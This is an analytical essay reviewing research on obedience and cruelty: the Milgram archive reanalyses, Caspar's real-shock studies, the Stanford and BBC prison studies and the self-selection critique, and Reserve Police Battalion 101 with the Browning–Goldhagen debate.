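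Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, revisited an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, who had compared what participants believed with what they did. Of the 656 people whose questionnaires they used, 56 percent had refused at some point. Perry told Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims about obedience*, that those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to refuse. She concludes that empathy was a major reason for refusing and that many obedient people had seen through the deception.

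In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reject the idea that participants generally obeyed because they thought the shocks were fake. Summarising their case in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they write that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and that people who thought the shocks were fake would have had no reason to be so upset.

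The two teams seem to contradict each other, but the figures that Milgram printed in his book show how both can be right:

| What participants later said about the shocks | Refused | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully believed they were real | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| Had doubts, but thought they were probably real | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| Were not sure | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Thought they were probably or certainly not real | 8.8% | 20.0% |

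Of those who refused, 85 percent leaned towards believing the shocks were real, as did 74 percent of those who continued. Believers were more likely to refuse. Since 56 percent of all participants refused, the table implies that about 62 percent of those who fully believed in the shocks did so, compared with 36 percent of those who thought the shocks were probably or certainly fake.

The table also shows that disbelief can explain little of the obedience. About 38 percent of the people who fully believed the shocks were real went to 450 volts, compared with 44 percent of all participants. Excluding everyone who had any doubt would therefore lower Milgram's average by about six percentage points, leaving it still far above the psychiatrists' forecast.

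These answers are imperfect evidence because people gave them after learning the truth. Participants who had gone to the end had good reason to remember more doubt than they had felt. If they did, disbelief explains even less than the table suggests. However, some people may have understated their doubts because they did not want to admit that the deception had failed.

Russell argues, following earlier work with a colleague, Gregory, that the experiment could test participants even if they weren't certain the shocks were real. A wall separated most of them from the learner, so even a suspicious participant who continued was risking someone else's safety. In the version with friends and relatives, one man said he didn't believe in the shocks. When the experimenter asked why he didn't go on, he answered, "I can't take that chance."

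This is a good reply to the claim that doubters did nothing wrong, but it changes what the experiment measures. Someone who shoots into a tent he thinks is probably empty has shown how much risk he will impose on other people, but not that he would shoot a person he could see.

Not everyone who denied having done harm thought the shocks were fake. One participant told the interviewer, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." He may well have believed that the learner was in pain and assumed that the experimenter would prevent anything worse. Such trust can also help people take part in real cruelty, when each assumes that a superior has checked that it is acceptable.

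### Pressure from the experimenter

Participants were free to leave and could keep their money, but some scholars think the experimenter still coerced them. He put more pressure on them than Milgram reported. Russell describes recordings in which the experimenter used five prods that appear nowhere in Milgram's publications, and one session in which he left the room, supposedly to ask whether the learner was willing to continue. Perry found that the experimenter kept to the four prods early on but became more insistent later. In the version with women, he told one participant 26 times to continue. Men and women obeyed at almost the same rate, but because he pushed the women harder, this doesn't show that the sexes were equally obedient.

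Milgram also built pressure to continue into the design, through features he called "binding factors". Paying participants made them feel that they owed him their cooperation, and each shock was only slightly stronger than the last, so there was no obvious place to stop. Before the official experiments, he adjusted the procedure until nearly everyone went to the end in a pilot where participants could neither see nor hear the learner. He then added the learner's pounding on the wall because he wanted some people to refuse. The 65 percent obedience rate was therefore the result of a deliberate search for a situation that put strong pressure on people to obey.

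It is less clear that open bullying kept participants going. In The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, Kaposi reports on recordings of 140 sessions. The experimenter hardly ever tried to intimidate participants, and when he argued with them they tended to quit at once. He used "Please continue" nearly three times as often as all the other prods together, and it almost always worked. One woman heard no scream after giving a 405-volt shock and wondered aloud whether the learner was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and she went on to give the learner 420 volts.

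Kaposi regards "Please continue" as a subtle form of violence because it dismissed participants' worries. He and Sumeghy make a similar argument about the experimenter's failure to correct mistakes in the memory test. They propose that his silence compromised participants' freedom to choose, because the stated rules no longer applied but participants still had to give the shocks. This is a very broad idea of coercion. "Please continue" also had an advantage over the other prods, because the experimenter used it first on everyone who hesitated and saved the rest for the more determined.

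Kaposi also found that the experimenter made almost no attempt to inspire participants. This is a problem for the theory of engaged followership, in which the leader's role is to make the cause attractive. Haslam and Reicher could answer that the Yale laboratory and the scientist's coat had already made it attractive.

Together, the archive studies favour Hollander and Turowetz's view that people obeyed for several reasons. Milgram counted as obedient one participant who trusted the university, another who thought he had seen through the deception, and a third who could not bring herself to walk out on a polite experimenter.

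### Real shocks under orders

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar uses real but mild electric shocks, so her participants have less reason to doubt that they are hurting someone. They make the choice many times because brain measurements are too noisy to interpret from a single decision. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) wrote that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested disobeyed, 21 of them for the victim's sake. Her figures are only loosely comparable with Milgram's, since a mild shock is a much smaller harm than 450 volts. But they make it hard to argue that people in laboratories obey only because they think the shocks are fake.

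Caspar and her colleagues found that people who followed orders felt less responsible than people who chose freely, and responded less to the victim's pain. They also had a weaker sense of agency, which is the feeling of making something happen. Researchers measure it indirectly, by asking people to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. People give shorter estimates when they act voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. These findings are probably the best evidence for Milgram's claim about responsibility, but they don't show whether feeling less responsible is a cause of obedience or a result of it.

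For *When the brain says “No!”* (2024), Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar wanted to compare obedience with refusal in a brain scanner, but nobody refused in their pilot sessions. Participants explained that they hadn't dared to disobey in a hospital. So the team began telling people that they didn't have to follow the instructions and that the decision was ultimately theirs.

Fifty-seven young adults took part in the full study. Each lay in the scanner and watched live video of another person's hand. A voice ordered 80 shocks in each of two runs and, on 40 other trials, told the participant not to give one. Participants earned five cents for every shock they gave. The victim was an actor, and the team had secretly lowered the current until it caused a twitch but no pain.

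This time almost everyone refused at least once. About three-quarters of participants disobeyed at least a tenth of the orders to give a shock, and 14 disobeyed more than 90 percent of them in both runs. The team did not randomly assign people to hear the new instruction, but the change from no refusals to refusals by nearly everyone is very large. It suggests that many obedient volunteers assume they have no right to refuse, or that refusing would spoil the study.

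People still differed greatly under the same instructions, and each person mostly behaved the same way in both runs. When they did obey, people who refused more often showed more activity in brain regions associated with moral judgement and with thinking about what others think and feel. This fits the idea that people refuse when they keep the victim in mind. But each of these regions has several functions, and a correlation with refusal does not show that the activity causes people to refuse.

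Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, then compared the civilians with 53 officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets refused somewhat less. In the two runs, 62 and 66 percent of them disobeyed at least a tenth of the orders to give a shock, compared with 75 and 71 percent of civilians. Only six cadets refused more than 90 percent of the time. Five civilians repeatedly shocked the victim after the experimenter had told them not to, but no cadet did. Greed for five cents could explain their behaviour as well as a taste for hurting others could, so these five people are not evidence of how common sadism is.

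Military training may not explain the cadets' behaviour, because young people who want to become officers may differ from their peers before they enrol, and this self-selection would produce the same gap. The incentives also differed. Civilians kept the money they earned, while the cadets, who are not allowed to earn extra income during working hours, gave theirs to charity, so each shock a cadet refused to give meant five cents less for the charity.

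The cadets who refused most often also said they had felt worst about the shocks they did give. The correlations, between 0.47 and 0.65, are large for psychology. But the cadets answered these questions after the session, and someone who has just refused dozens of orders may describe his feelings in a way that fits what he did.

### Traits of obeyers and refusers

In 1966, Elms and Milgram made the first serious comparison of obedient and defiant participants, testing 20 men from each group. The obedient men scored higher on the F scale, Adorno and colleagues' questionnaire for measuring the authoritarian personality. A standard clinical inventory showed few differences. With groups this small, the averages have to differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects. The men also took the tests after the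 experiment, which may have changed how they answered questions about authority.

The psychologist Thomas Blass reviewed the research in 1991 and concluded that personality and situation both matter, often in combination. Authoritarian people tended to obey more, but the evidence on other traits was patchy. Burger later measured empathy and the desire for control in his replication. FORRT's teaching resource *Obedience to Authority* reports that neither had more than a very small effect on obedience. Burger stopped at 150 volts, so he could have missed an effect of empathy on later refusals.

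For a study published in 2015, Laurent Bègue and colleagues telephoned 66 people who had taken part in the French game-show experiment eight months earlier and gave them a personality questionnaire disguised as an opinion poll. People who scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness had given stronger shocks, and those further to the political left had given weaker ones.

Agreeable people are considerate and dislike quarrels, while conscientious people finish what they have agreed to do. The game show host was asking participants to cooperate and to finish. Agreeable people are generally less aggressive than others, so if the result is right, agreeableness interacts with the situation, restraining cruelty when nobody asks for it and encouraging it when a person in charge does.

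This result is too uncertain to rely on yet. With 66 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, and an observed correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.06 to 0.51. The eight-month delay may also have affected the personality scores. Agreeableness and conscientiousness are fairly stable over that period, but a woman who remembered shocking a screaming man might have preferred to describe herself as good-natured, or as someone who keeps her promises.

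### The philosophers' inference

Some philosophers have concluded from Milgram's and similar experiments that character explains very little of what people do. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that when most people give the maximum shock, a shared character defect is an implausible explanation. He thought that people habitually overrate character as an explanation of behaviour, and that character traits as ordinarily understood might not exist.

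John Doris developed the argument in *Lack of Character* (2002), concluding that few people have robust traits such as compassion. Someone with robust compassion would behave compassionately in many different situations, including ones that make it difficult, but experiments show that minor changes in the situation greatly alter how people behave. Doris accepts that people have much narrower traits. A sailor might be reliably brave in storms, for example, but reliably timid with his employer.

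The philosophers got their evidence from social psychologists, and Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, charges that this field selects for gloomy stories about human nature. He argues that journals and news media reward dramatic findings. He also suggests, as an interpretation he has not demonstrated, that bleak findings last because they give experts something to correct through training and supervision. In three introductory textbooks, he found that chapters on subjects such as conformity, prejudice and aggression took up about four times as many pages as chapters on helping and cooperation. Milgram also reported his results selectively. According to Russell, Milgram's book left out the version with friends and relatives, in which only 3 of 20 people obeyed, although he privately recognised it as a powerful demonstration of disobedience.

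Lönnqvist's charge helps explain why the 65 percent figure became famous and the 15 percent figure did not. It does not make the 65 percent figure wrong, and he agrees that the experiments demonstrate the influence of situations. His page count is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many pages each subject deserves. He also classed conformity as negative, but it can lead people to refuse too, and most of Milgram's participants who saw two other teachers refuse did the same. Exposés of famous experiments also attract attention, so the same incentives are a reason for caution about Milgram's critics.

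Psychologists who study individual differences have a more direct reply to Harman and Doris. Milgram tested each person once, in one version of the experiment, so he could not find out whether the same people would have refused in other versions. When the learner pounded on the wall, 14 of 40 participants refused, and when participants had to hold his hand to the shock plate, 28 of 40 did. The sort of people who made up the 14 might have refused in either version, with the second version also leading 14 slightly more compliant people to refuse. In that case, people's character would still determine who refused most readily, even though the situation changed how many refused. Milgram's data are not enough to confirm this either. Some of the variation within a version probably came from the experimenter, who pushed some participants much harder than others.

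A single occasion is also a poor measure of a trait, as the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued from 1979 onwards. Suppose that people's behaviour in any one situation correlates at only 0.20 with their behaviour in any other. If an investigator averages each person's behaviour over 20 situations, and then over another 20, the correlation between the two averages will be

(20 × 0.20) / (1 + 19 × 0.20) = 4 / 4.8 ≈ 0.83.

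Doris accepts that averages can be predictable, but replies that you can't use them to predict whether a person will behave decently on a particular occasion when it matters. A prison governor who hires guards to deal with thousands of prisoners could still learn a lot from the guards' average behaviour. But a prisoner can't rely on his guard's record of good temper when an officer orders a beating.

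## Mock prisons: do roles make people cruel?

Milgram's experimenter told participants to continue each time they hesitated. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set out to learn what people would do with power over others when nobody ordered each act of harm. He and two graduate students, Craig Haney and Curtis Banks, built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and staffed it with volunteers. They concluded that the prison situation was enough to make normal young men cruel. The study became famous as the Stanford Prison Experiment, but it is much weaker evidence than Milgram's.

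### The Stanford Prison Experiment

Seventy-five men answered a newspaper advertisement offering $15 a day to join a psychological study of prison life. In *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, Haney, Banks and Zimbardo report that they asked the applicants about their health, families and criminal past, and kept the 24 who seemed most stable, most mature and least antisocial. These men were college students, nearly all white and mostly middle class, and did not know each other. The researchers randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. In the end, eleven men served as guards and ten as prisoners.

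The day before the prison opened, the participants took tests of authoritarianism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and general personality, none of which measured sadism. Guards and prisoners had similar average scores.

Real police officers arrested the prisoners at their homes on a Sunday. At the mock prison, the staff stripped them, sprayed them with deodorant to simulate delousing, and gave each a numbered smock, a stocking cap and an ankle chain. Guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried batons. They worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three and went home between shifts. The team told them to keep reasonable order and forbade them to hit anyone.

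The first roll-calls took about ten minutes, but the guards lengthened them each day until some lasted for hours. After the first day, the guards treated eating, sleeping, going to the toilet and wearing glasses as privileges that prisoners had to earn. The prisoners rebelled on the second day, and the guards put the rebellion down and became harsher. One prisoner broke down that day. On the fourth day, three of five prisoners at a mock parole hearing offered to give up all their pay to be released. When they heard that the staff would have to discuss it, they went quietly back to their cells. Zimbardo later wrote that guards had also hooded prisoners, made them clean toilets with their bare hands and had them simulate sodomy.

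The team released five prisoners early, four of them because of crying, rage or severe anxiety, and stopped the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. The 1973 paper attributes the decision to stop to the participants' unexpectedly intense reactions. Zimbardo later gave much of the credit to Christina Maslach, a young psychologist he was dating, who visited the prison and objected to what she saw.

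Only some of the guards were cruel. Haney and colleagues judged that at least a third, or about four of the eleven, had become far more aggressive and dehumanising than anyone would expect in a simulation. Others were strict but kept to the rules, and a few hardly used their power. One was upset enough to consider asking to become a prisoner. The evening shift gave orders more than twice as often as the other two shifts. On each shift the most hostile guard took the lead and others copied him, while the milder guards never contradicted him.

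Dave Eshelman, the most notorious guard on the evening shift, later said he had modelled himself on the prison captain in the film *Cool Hand Luke* and had been running a little experiment of his own. This recollection may be partly an excuse. If it is accurate, he initiated cruelty, and some of the other guards' cruelty depended on his being there.

### The case for the role

Haney and colleagues wrote that the guards' aggression became a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and asserting the power that went with it. They thought they had largely ruled out explanations based on character, because they had picked normal men, assigned the roles at random, and found that the tests did not predict which guards would be harsh.

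The personality tests had little chance of predicting the guards' behaviour. With eleven guards, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant, and personality traits rarely predict behaviour that well. The team had also made the participants more alike by choosing the most stable applicants. Haney and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that they could not say personality had no important effect in such situations. Among the prisoners, authoritarianism seemed to matter a great deal. Those who scored higher on it lasted longer in the mock prison, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

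The guards all had the same role, so the role can't explain why they differed from one another. At most, it explains why guards humiliated prisoners and not the reverse. Testing whether being a guard is enough to produce cruelty would require other mock prisons where the guards had the same power but different instructions.

### What the staff told the guards

Haney and colleagues said they had deliberately given the guards only minimal guidelines. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier searched the experiment's archive and interviewed 15 of the participants. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), he reported that the guards had received detailed instructions. Part of this was already public, because in Zimbardo's own 1992 film he tells the guards that they can create boredom and fear and will take away the prisoners' individuality.

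After that talk the prison's "warden", an undergraduate named David Jaffe, briefed the guards for five or six hours. He told them to order prisoners around and never to make requests. When one guard worried that "some of these sadisms" might cause serious problems, Jaffe answered that they could get prisoners to the health centre very fast. Eleven of the 17 prison rules, which the guards had supposedly drawn up with Jaffe, were copies of rules he had written for an earlier mock prison. One guard withdrew after the orientation because he expected too much harassment. Another wrote to Zimbardo afterwards that Jaffe had given them "very good sado-creative ideas".

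These details appear in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, a 2019 paper by Alexander Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel that closely examines one recording. Haslam and Reicher also proposed the theory of engaged followership. In the recording, Jaffe spends 18 minutes trying to make a reluctant guard tougher. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* identifies the guard as John Mark. Jaffe said that every guard had to be a "tough guard", that the experiment would fall apart if the guards did, and that its results would help to reform prisons. He said "we", "us" or "our" about once every 30 words. Haslam and colleagues think he was trying to make Mark identify with the researchers and see harshness as a service to a good cause.

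The recording is strong evidence that the staff pressed guards to be harsh, but weak evidence that this kind of pressure works. Mark told Jaffe that if it were up to him, he would do nothing and let things cool off, and Mark never became cruel. Haslam and colleagues concede that they can't say whether the staff's leadership caused the other guards' cruelty, since those guards might have behaved the same way without it.

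In 1979 Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams ran mock prisons in which they told guards to be authoritarian, democratic or participatory. Only the authoritarian instructions produced behaviour like that of the guards in the Stanford prison experiment. This suggests that instructions make a large difference to how guards behave, even when they all have the same role.

Instructions do not explain everything the Stanford guards did. One guard conspired to leave a prisoner in solitary confinement all night, longer than the guards' own rules allowed, and tried to hide this from the researchers, whom he considered too soft. Guards also often harassed prisoners more when alone with them and out of range of the recording equipment. Haslam and colleagues argue that committed followers improvise according to what they think a leader wants. This may explain some of the guards' inventiveness, but it explains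 poorly why a guard tried to deceive the people he was supposedly following.

Zimbardo denied that any of the criticism changed the main conclusion. In his 2018 *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, he called the experiment a "cautionary tale" about underestimating how far "social roles and external pressures" can influence people. This claim is more defensible than the one he and his students made in 1973, because a warden who tells guards to be tough is an external pressure. It also makes the experiment much less distinctive, because it allows that the people in charge asked for at least part of the behavior they got, as in Milgram's laboratory. In the 1973 account, people became cruel without anyone asking them to.

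Zimbardo and Haney responded to the archive research in 2020. Le Texier wrote a rejoinder, *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020), which the journal rejected, partly because of its tone. After Zimbardo died in October 2024, a guest post on Retraction Watch, *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*, raised the possibility of retracting the original paper.

### Who answers an advertisement about prison life

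Even without any coaching, the guards might have been unusual people, since random assignment doesn't affect who volunteers. Suppose one student in ten would abuse prisoners if made a guard, but an advertisement about prison life attracts volunteers of whom one in three would. Of 24 such volunteers, eight are potential abusers, and random assignment puts about four of them among the 12 guards and four among the 12 prisoners. The two groups get the same average scores on every test. Four guards then become abusive and no prisoner does, because prisoners have no power.

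Being a guard made the difference, since the four potential abusers among the prisoners hurt nobody, but it would be wrong to conclude that a third of all students would abuse prisoners if they were made guards. Twelve guards drawn from the whole student body would include about one abuser, who might find nobody on his shift willing to join in.

Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland tested whether the advertisement attracts unusual people. The figures here come from a manuscript of their 2007 paper, Carnahan and McFarland, in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*. They placed advertisements in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering men $70 a day, roughly what $15 had been worth in 1971. One version asked for volunteers for "a psychological study of prison life" and the other left out the last three words. After excluding 48 applicants with a history of mental illness, crime or repeated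 antisocial behaviour, sometimes in their families, they had 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other. All had filled in seven personality scales, scored from 1 to 5:

| Trait | Prison study | Unspecified study | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.2 | 2.5 | +0.87 |
| Social dominance | 2.6 | 2.0 | +0.72 |
| Narcissism | 3.7 | 3.3 | +0.70 |
| Machiavellianism | 3.0 | 2.7 | +0.56 |
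| Authoritarianism | 2.7 | 2.4 | +0.39 |
| Empathy | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.44 |
| Altruism | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.43 |

Social dominance here means support for some groups ranking above others. The last column gives estimates based on the test statistics in the manuscript. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.87 means that a random volunteer for the prison study would be more aggressive than a random volunteer for the other study about 73 percent of the time. For authoritarianism, the figure is 61 percent.

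All seven differences were in the direction Carnahan and McFarland had predicted, but the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and make statistical significance easier to reach. The differences in authoritarianism, empathy and altruism would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-tailed test. The prison volunteers were also not extreme. A statistical model used the seven scores to predict which advertisement each man had answered, and it correctly classified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers.

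Applicants might have exaggerated their toughness because they thought a prison study called for it. To check, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the scales as if they were applying for either the prison study or the other one, and found no difference on any scale. Aggressive men might have volunteered despite the chance of becoming prisoners because they felt suited to either role. Male students who rated the public image of prisoners and guards thought most people saw both as more aggressive and domineering than the average man.

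Haney and Zimbardo replied in *Persistent Dispositionalism in Interactionist Clothing* (2009). As the title suggests, they thought Carnahan and McFarland were bringing back the old explanation by character under a new name. Haney and Zimbardo's data from 1971 give them some support, since the average scores of guards and prisoners on the general personality inventory were all close to the middle of the range for American men. McFarland and Carnahan answered in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009). They said they appreciated the experiment but thought that, as a model of how situations work, it neglected both self-selection and selection by others.

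Carnahan and McFarland also tried to show that the Stanford volunteers had been unusual. The volunteers averaged about 4.6 on the authoritarianism scale, well above the 3.8 average of the people on whom Adorno and colleagues had developed it, and nearly as high as a sample of prisoners at San Quentin. This comparison is unreliable because Haney and colleagues report an average of 7.78 for the mock prisoners who stayed to the end, but the original scale only went up to 7. They must have scored it differently or misprinted the number.

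Carnahan and McFarland showed that a few words in an advertisement can change who volunteers. They did not run a mock prison, so nobody knows whether their Kentucky and Tennessee volunteers would have made crueller guards. It is also unknown whether the Stanford volunteers differed from other students in the way these volunteers did. In a passage quoted by The Psychologist, Carnahan and McFarland suggest that such volunteers may also have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". This is plausible, since the Stanford guards followed the most hostile man on each shift, but it has not been tested.

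### The BBC Prison Study

In December 2001 Reicher and Haslam ran their own mock prison, which the BBC filmed and then broadcast in 2002. They published the results in 2006. They chose 15 men of varied ages and backgrounds from more than 300 applicants. They sorted the men into groups of three who were alike on traits such as authoritarianism and social dominance, then randomly assigned one man in each group to be a guard and the other two to be prisoners. With so few people, this made the guards and prisoners more comparable than random assignment alone would have.

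The five guards had better food and quarters than the prisoners and could punish them. The researchers forbade violence, as at Stanford, but did not tell the guards how to behave or help run the prison. An independent ethics committee could stop the study.

At first the researchers let the prisoners believe that one of them could earn promotion to guard, and the prisoners competed for it. After the promotion on the third day, the researchers announced that there would be no more. With no hope of leaving their group individually, the prisoners began to act together. The guards never acted together; several disliked having authority over the others, and they couldn't agree on how to use it. Haslam and colleagues note that the guards showed no inclination to treat prisoners cruelly. On the sixth day some of the prisoners broke out of their cells and the guards' regime collapsed.

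The participants then set up a commune in which former guards and prisoners were equals. Soon some men would not do their share or obey its rules, and its supporters had no way to make them. A few participants planned to take over as guards and run a much harsher regime than the first, and they asked for black berets and dark glasses. Supporters of the commune were losing the will to resist, and scores on authoritarianism had risen. The researchers ended the study on the eighth day, two days early, before the takeover could happen.

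Lönnqvist uses the study as a counterexample to Stanford because in it uncoached guards did not become coercive and participants organised themselves more equally. This is fair for the first six days but leaves out the plan for a takeover. Reicher and Haslam concluded that people become willing to accept tyranny when their groups fail and they can't create a workable order of their own. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a single failed commune. It is also unclear how cruel the new guards would have been, since they never had any prisoners.

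The most obvious reason to doubt the results is that the study was televised. The guards knew that their families, employers and millions of strangers would see them, and this alone might have kept them gentle. Zimbardo objected to the study on such grounds and called Haslam and Reicher's criticisms of his own work "scientifically irresponsible". But the cameras don't easily explain why men who had been careful about their image then proposed a harsh regime on television, although some may have wanted to liven up the programme. The two sides later settled some of their differences. In a joint statement, Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues (2018), who included Haslam and Reicher, called both prison studies valid.

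### What two small studies can support

The two experiments had 16 guards between them, but the guards in each prison watched and copied one another, so their behaviour can't be counted as 16 independent results. The evidence is closer to two results, one from Stanford, where the guards were cruel, and one from Britain, where they were not.

Being given the role of guard is not enough to make people cruel. The British guards had uniforms, keys and the power to punish, yet they did not become cruel, and neither did most of the guards at Stanford. The Stanford experiment still supports a narrower conclusion. Within six days, some young men who had passed a psychological screening humiliated strangers and caused them real distress, after the people in charge had encouraged them to be tough. A prison service that relied on such a screening and ignored what its officers told new guards would be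 taking a considerable risk.

Comparing the two prisons can't establish why they turned out differently. The Stanford guards had a warden who pushed them, but they were also American students in 1971, answered a different advertisement, worked in shifts with a few domineering colleagues, and didn't expect to appear on national television. Any of these might have mattered. Neither study can show what share of real prison recruits would become abusive, since the four men out of eleven who did so came from a group that had answered an advertisement and then been selected by the researchers.

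## German killing units and the men who organised the Holocaust

Nobody died in Milgram's laboratory or in the mock prisons, so explaining genocide requires evidence about people who killed. The best-documented group is Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of nearly 500 policemen from Hamburg that murdered Jews in occupied Poland. Psychiatry Podcast's *Ordinary Men Transcript*, an interview with the historian Christopher Browning, reports that the battalion shot 38,000 Jews and deported 45,000. The battalion matters to the dispute about cruelty because its commander let the men choose whether to take part just before their first massacre.

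### Who the men were

At least half of the victims of the Holocaust died between March 1942 and February 1943, according to figures in Browning (1991), *One Day in Jozefow*. Clearing the Polish ghettos took many men at a time when Germany was fighting for its survival in Russia. The SS therefore relied on auxiliaries recruited in prisoner-of-war camps and on battalions of the Order Police, Germany's regular uniformed police.

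The battalion's reservists were 39 on average, and the army considered them too old for the front. More than 60 percent were working class, mostly dockers, lorry drivers and the like, and about 35 percent were lower-middle-class men such as salesmen and clerks. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, in one of the least Nazified cities in Germany. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

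Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) concludes that nobody chose these men for their suitability as killers. He calls them the "dregs" of the available manpower. Self-selection is also unlikely to explain what the reservists did, since they were conscripts, and Germans who liked violence had better careers open to them elsewhere. However, a quarter of the reservists were party members, a high rate for mostly working-class men, so Browning thinks the police may have preferred party members when drafting them, though no document proves it. The noncommissioned officers had joined the police voluntarily before the war, to make a career or to avoid the army. Of the 32 about whom he has information, 22 were party members and seven belonged to the SS.

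### The offer at Józefów

On 12 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, the battalion's 53-year-old commander, told his officers that the next day they would round up about 1,800 Jews in the village of Józefów, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. One reserve lieutenant, whom Browning calls Buchmann, said he could not take part in shooting women and children, and was assigned to escort the labourers to Lublin.

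The other men found out at dawn, standing in a half-circle around Trapp, who was close to tears. He said that he disliked the orders but that they came from above, and reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. After a pause, one man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others then handed in their rifles too.

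A dozen men out of nearly 500 is between 2 and 3 percent, but that counts only those who would break ranks in public at a moment's notice. Others avoided the shooting less openly during the day. Several asked a sergeant for different work and were given guard duty, but their captain refused those who asked him. Some loitered around the trucks and tried to look busy. Others stopped after they had begun shooting. One stopped after killing an old woman, and another after discovering that his second victim was a mother from the German city of Kassel. Officers excused men who could not go on or had started to miss on purpose. Most of the shooters nevertheless continued until dusk, by which time they had killed about 1,500 people.

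The pattern resembles Milgram's results on distance from the victim. Each shooter in the first squads walked into the forest beside the person he was about to kill, made that person lie down and fired at point-blank range. Some men who had not stepped out after Trapp's speech found they could not do this, or could not do it again. But Trapp was a far weaker authority than Milgram's experimenter, because he wept, criticised his own orders and offered a way out. Browning therefore thinks conformity to the group mattered more at Józefów than deference to authority. A man who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades and might look like a coward to them, and in a unit stationed among hostile strangers he had nobody else to turn to.

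### Eager killers, compliant killers and refusers

After Józefów, the battalion moved to the northern part of the Lublin district. It carried out more shootings, drove Jews from the ghettos onto trains bound for the extermination camp at Treblinka, and searched the countryside for people who had escaped. The policemen called these searches "Jew hunts" and shot everyone they found.

Browning sees three groups emerge over these months. A nucleus of increasingly enthusiastic killers volunteered for firing squads and hunts. The largest group shot people and cleared ghettos when told to, but did not look for opportunities to kill, and sometimes spared someone when nobody was watching. A minority, which Browning puts at perhaps 10 percent and certainly no more than 20 percent of the men, refused to kill or evaded it. He gives no figure for the enthusiasts.

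He finds an "uncanny" resemblance to the guards in the Stanford prison experiment, of whom about a third were cruel and two were kind. The parallel adds little, because almost any group doing an unpleasant job will contain some people who enjoy it, some who avoid it and many in between. The Stanford proportions also come from just eleven men, whom the staff had coached.

The estimate of 10 to 20 percent is also rough, because it combines men who openly refused with men who hid behind a truck, and some of those had already shot people. Browning later compared it with a small police post at Mir in Belorussia, where 3 of 13 Germans, or 23 percent, stayed away from all operations against Jews. A sample of 13 is so small that the true rate among such policemen could be anywhere from about 5 to 54 percent. The records do show that some men refused and a clear majority killed.

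### How far to trust the interrogations

Nearly everything known about the men's conduct comes from their own statements to prosecutors. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the state prosecutor's office in Hamburg began investigating the battalion in 1962, and a court tried 14 of its members in 1967. Investigators questioned 210 former policemen, most of them more than twenty years after the events.

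These men had strong reasons to lie. The sociologist Michael Mann warns in *Nazis, II* (2012) that such testimony overstates fear, discipline and bureaucratic routine as motives, because the accused desperately denied having racist ones. West German law encouraged such denials, because a killing out of racial hatred counted as murder, and by the 1960s the time limit for prosecuting lesser forms of homicide had generally run out. Many of the policemen claimed that they had not heard Trapp's offer or could not remember it.

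A few men admitted that they had heard the offer and stayed in line, either because they feared looking cowardly or because they were cowards. These admissions are more believable because they did the men no good. Milgram had observed that people prefer to attribute their actions to obedience rather than conformity, since only obedience shifts the blame to someone else. Browning reasons that if some of the policemen admitted to conformity anyway, it must have been more important than they let on.

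The files are weakest on antisemitism, because the interrogators hardly asked about it and the policemen hardly mentioned it. Browning considers whether the policemen were silent because hatred of Jews had not motivated them or because it had motivated them too much, and concludes that one cannot tell which from their silence.

### Goldhagen's reading of the same files

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Daniel Goldhagen argued that the killers had wanted to kill. He drew on the same interrogations, along with records of other police units, camps and death marches. He defended the book that year in a debate published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996).

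Goldhagen agreed with Browning that the killers were ordinary Germans, often assigned haphazardly, and he did not think they had unusual personalities. He estimated that more than 100,000 Germans took part in the extermination. He claimed that ordinary Germans had, since the nineteenth century, shared a belief that Jews were a malevolent power that had to be eliminated. In his account, they absorbed this belief as children, much as they learned that the earth is round, so when Hitler's state organised the killing, the killers regarded it as just and necessary. Goldhagen concluded that the vast majority of other Germans would also have taken part.

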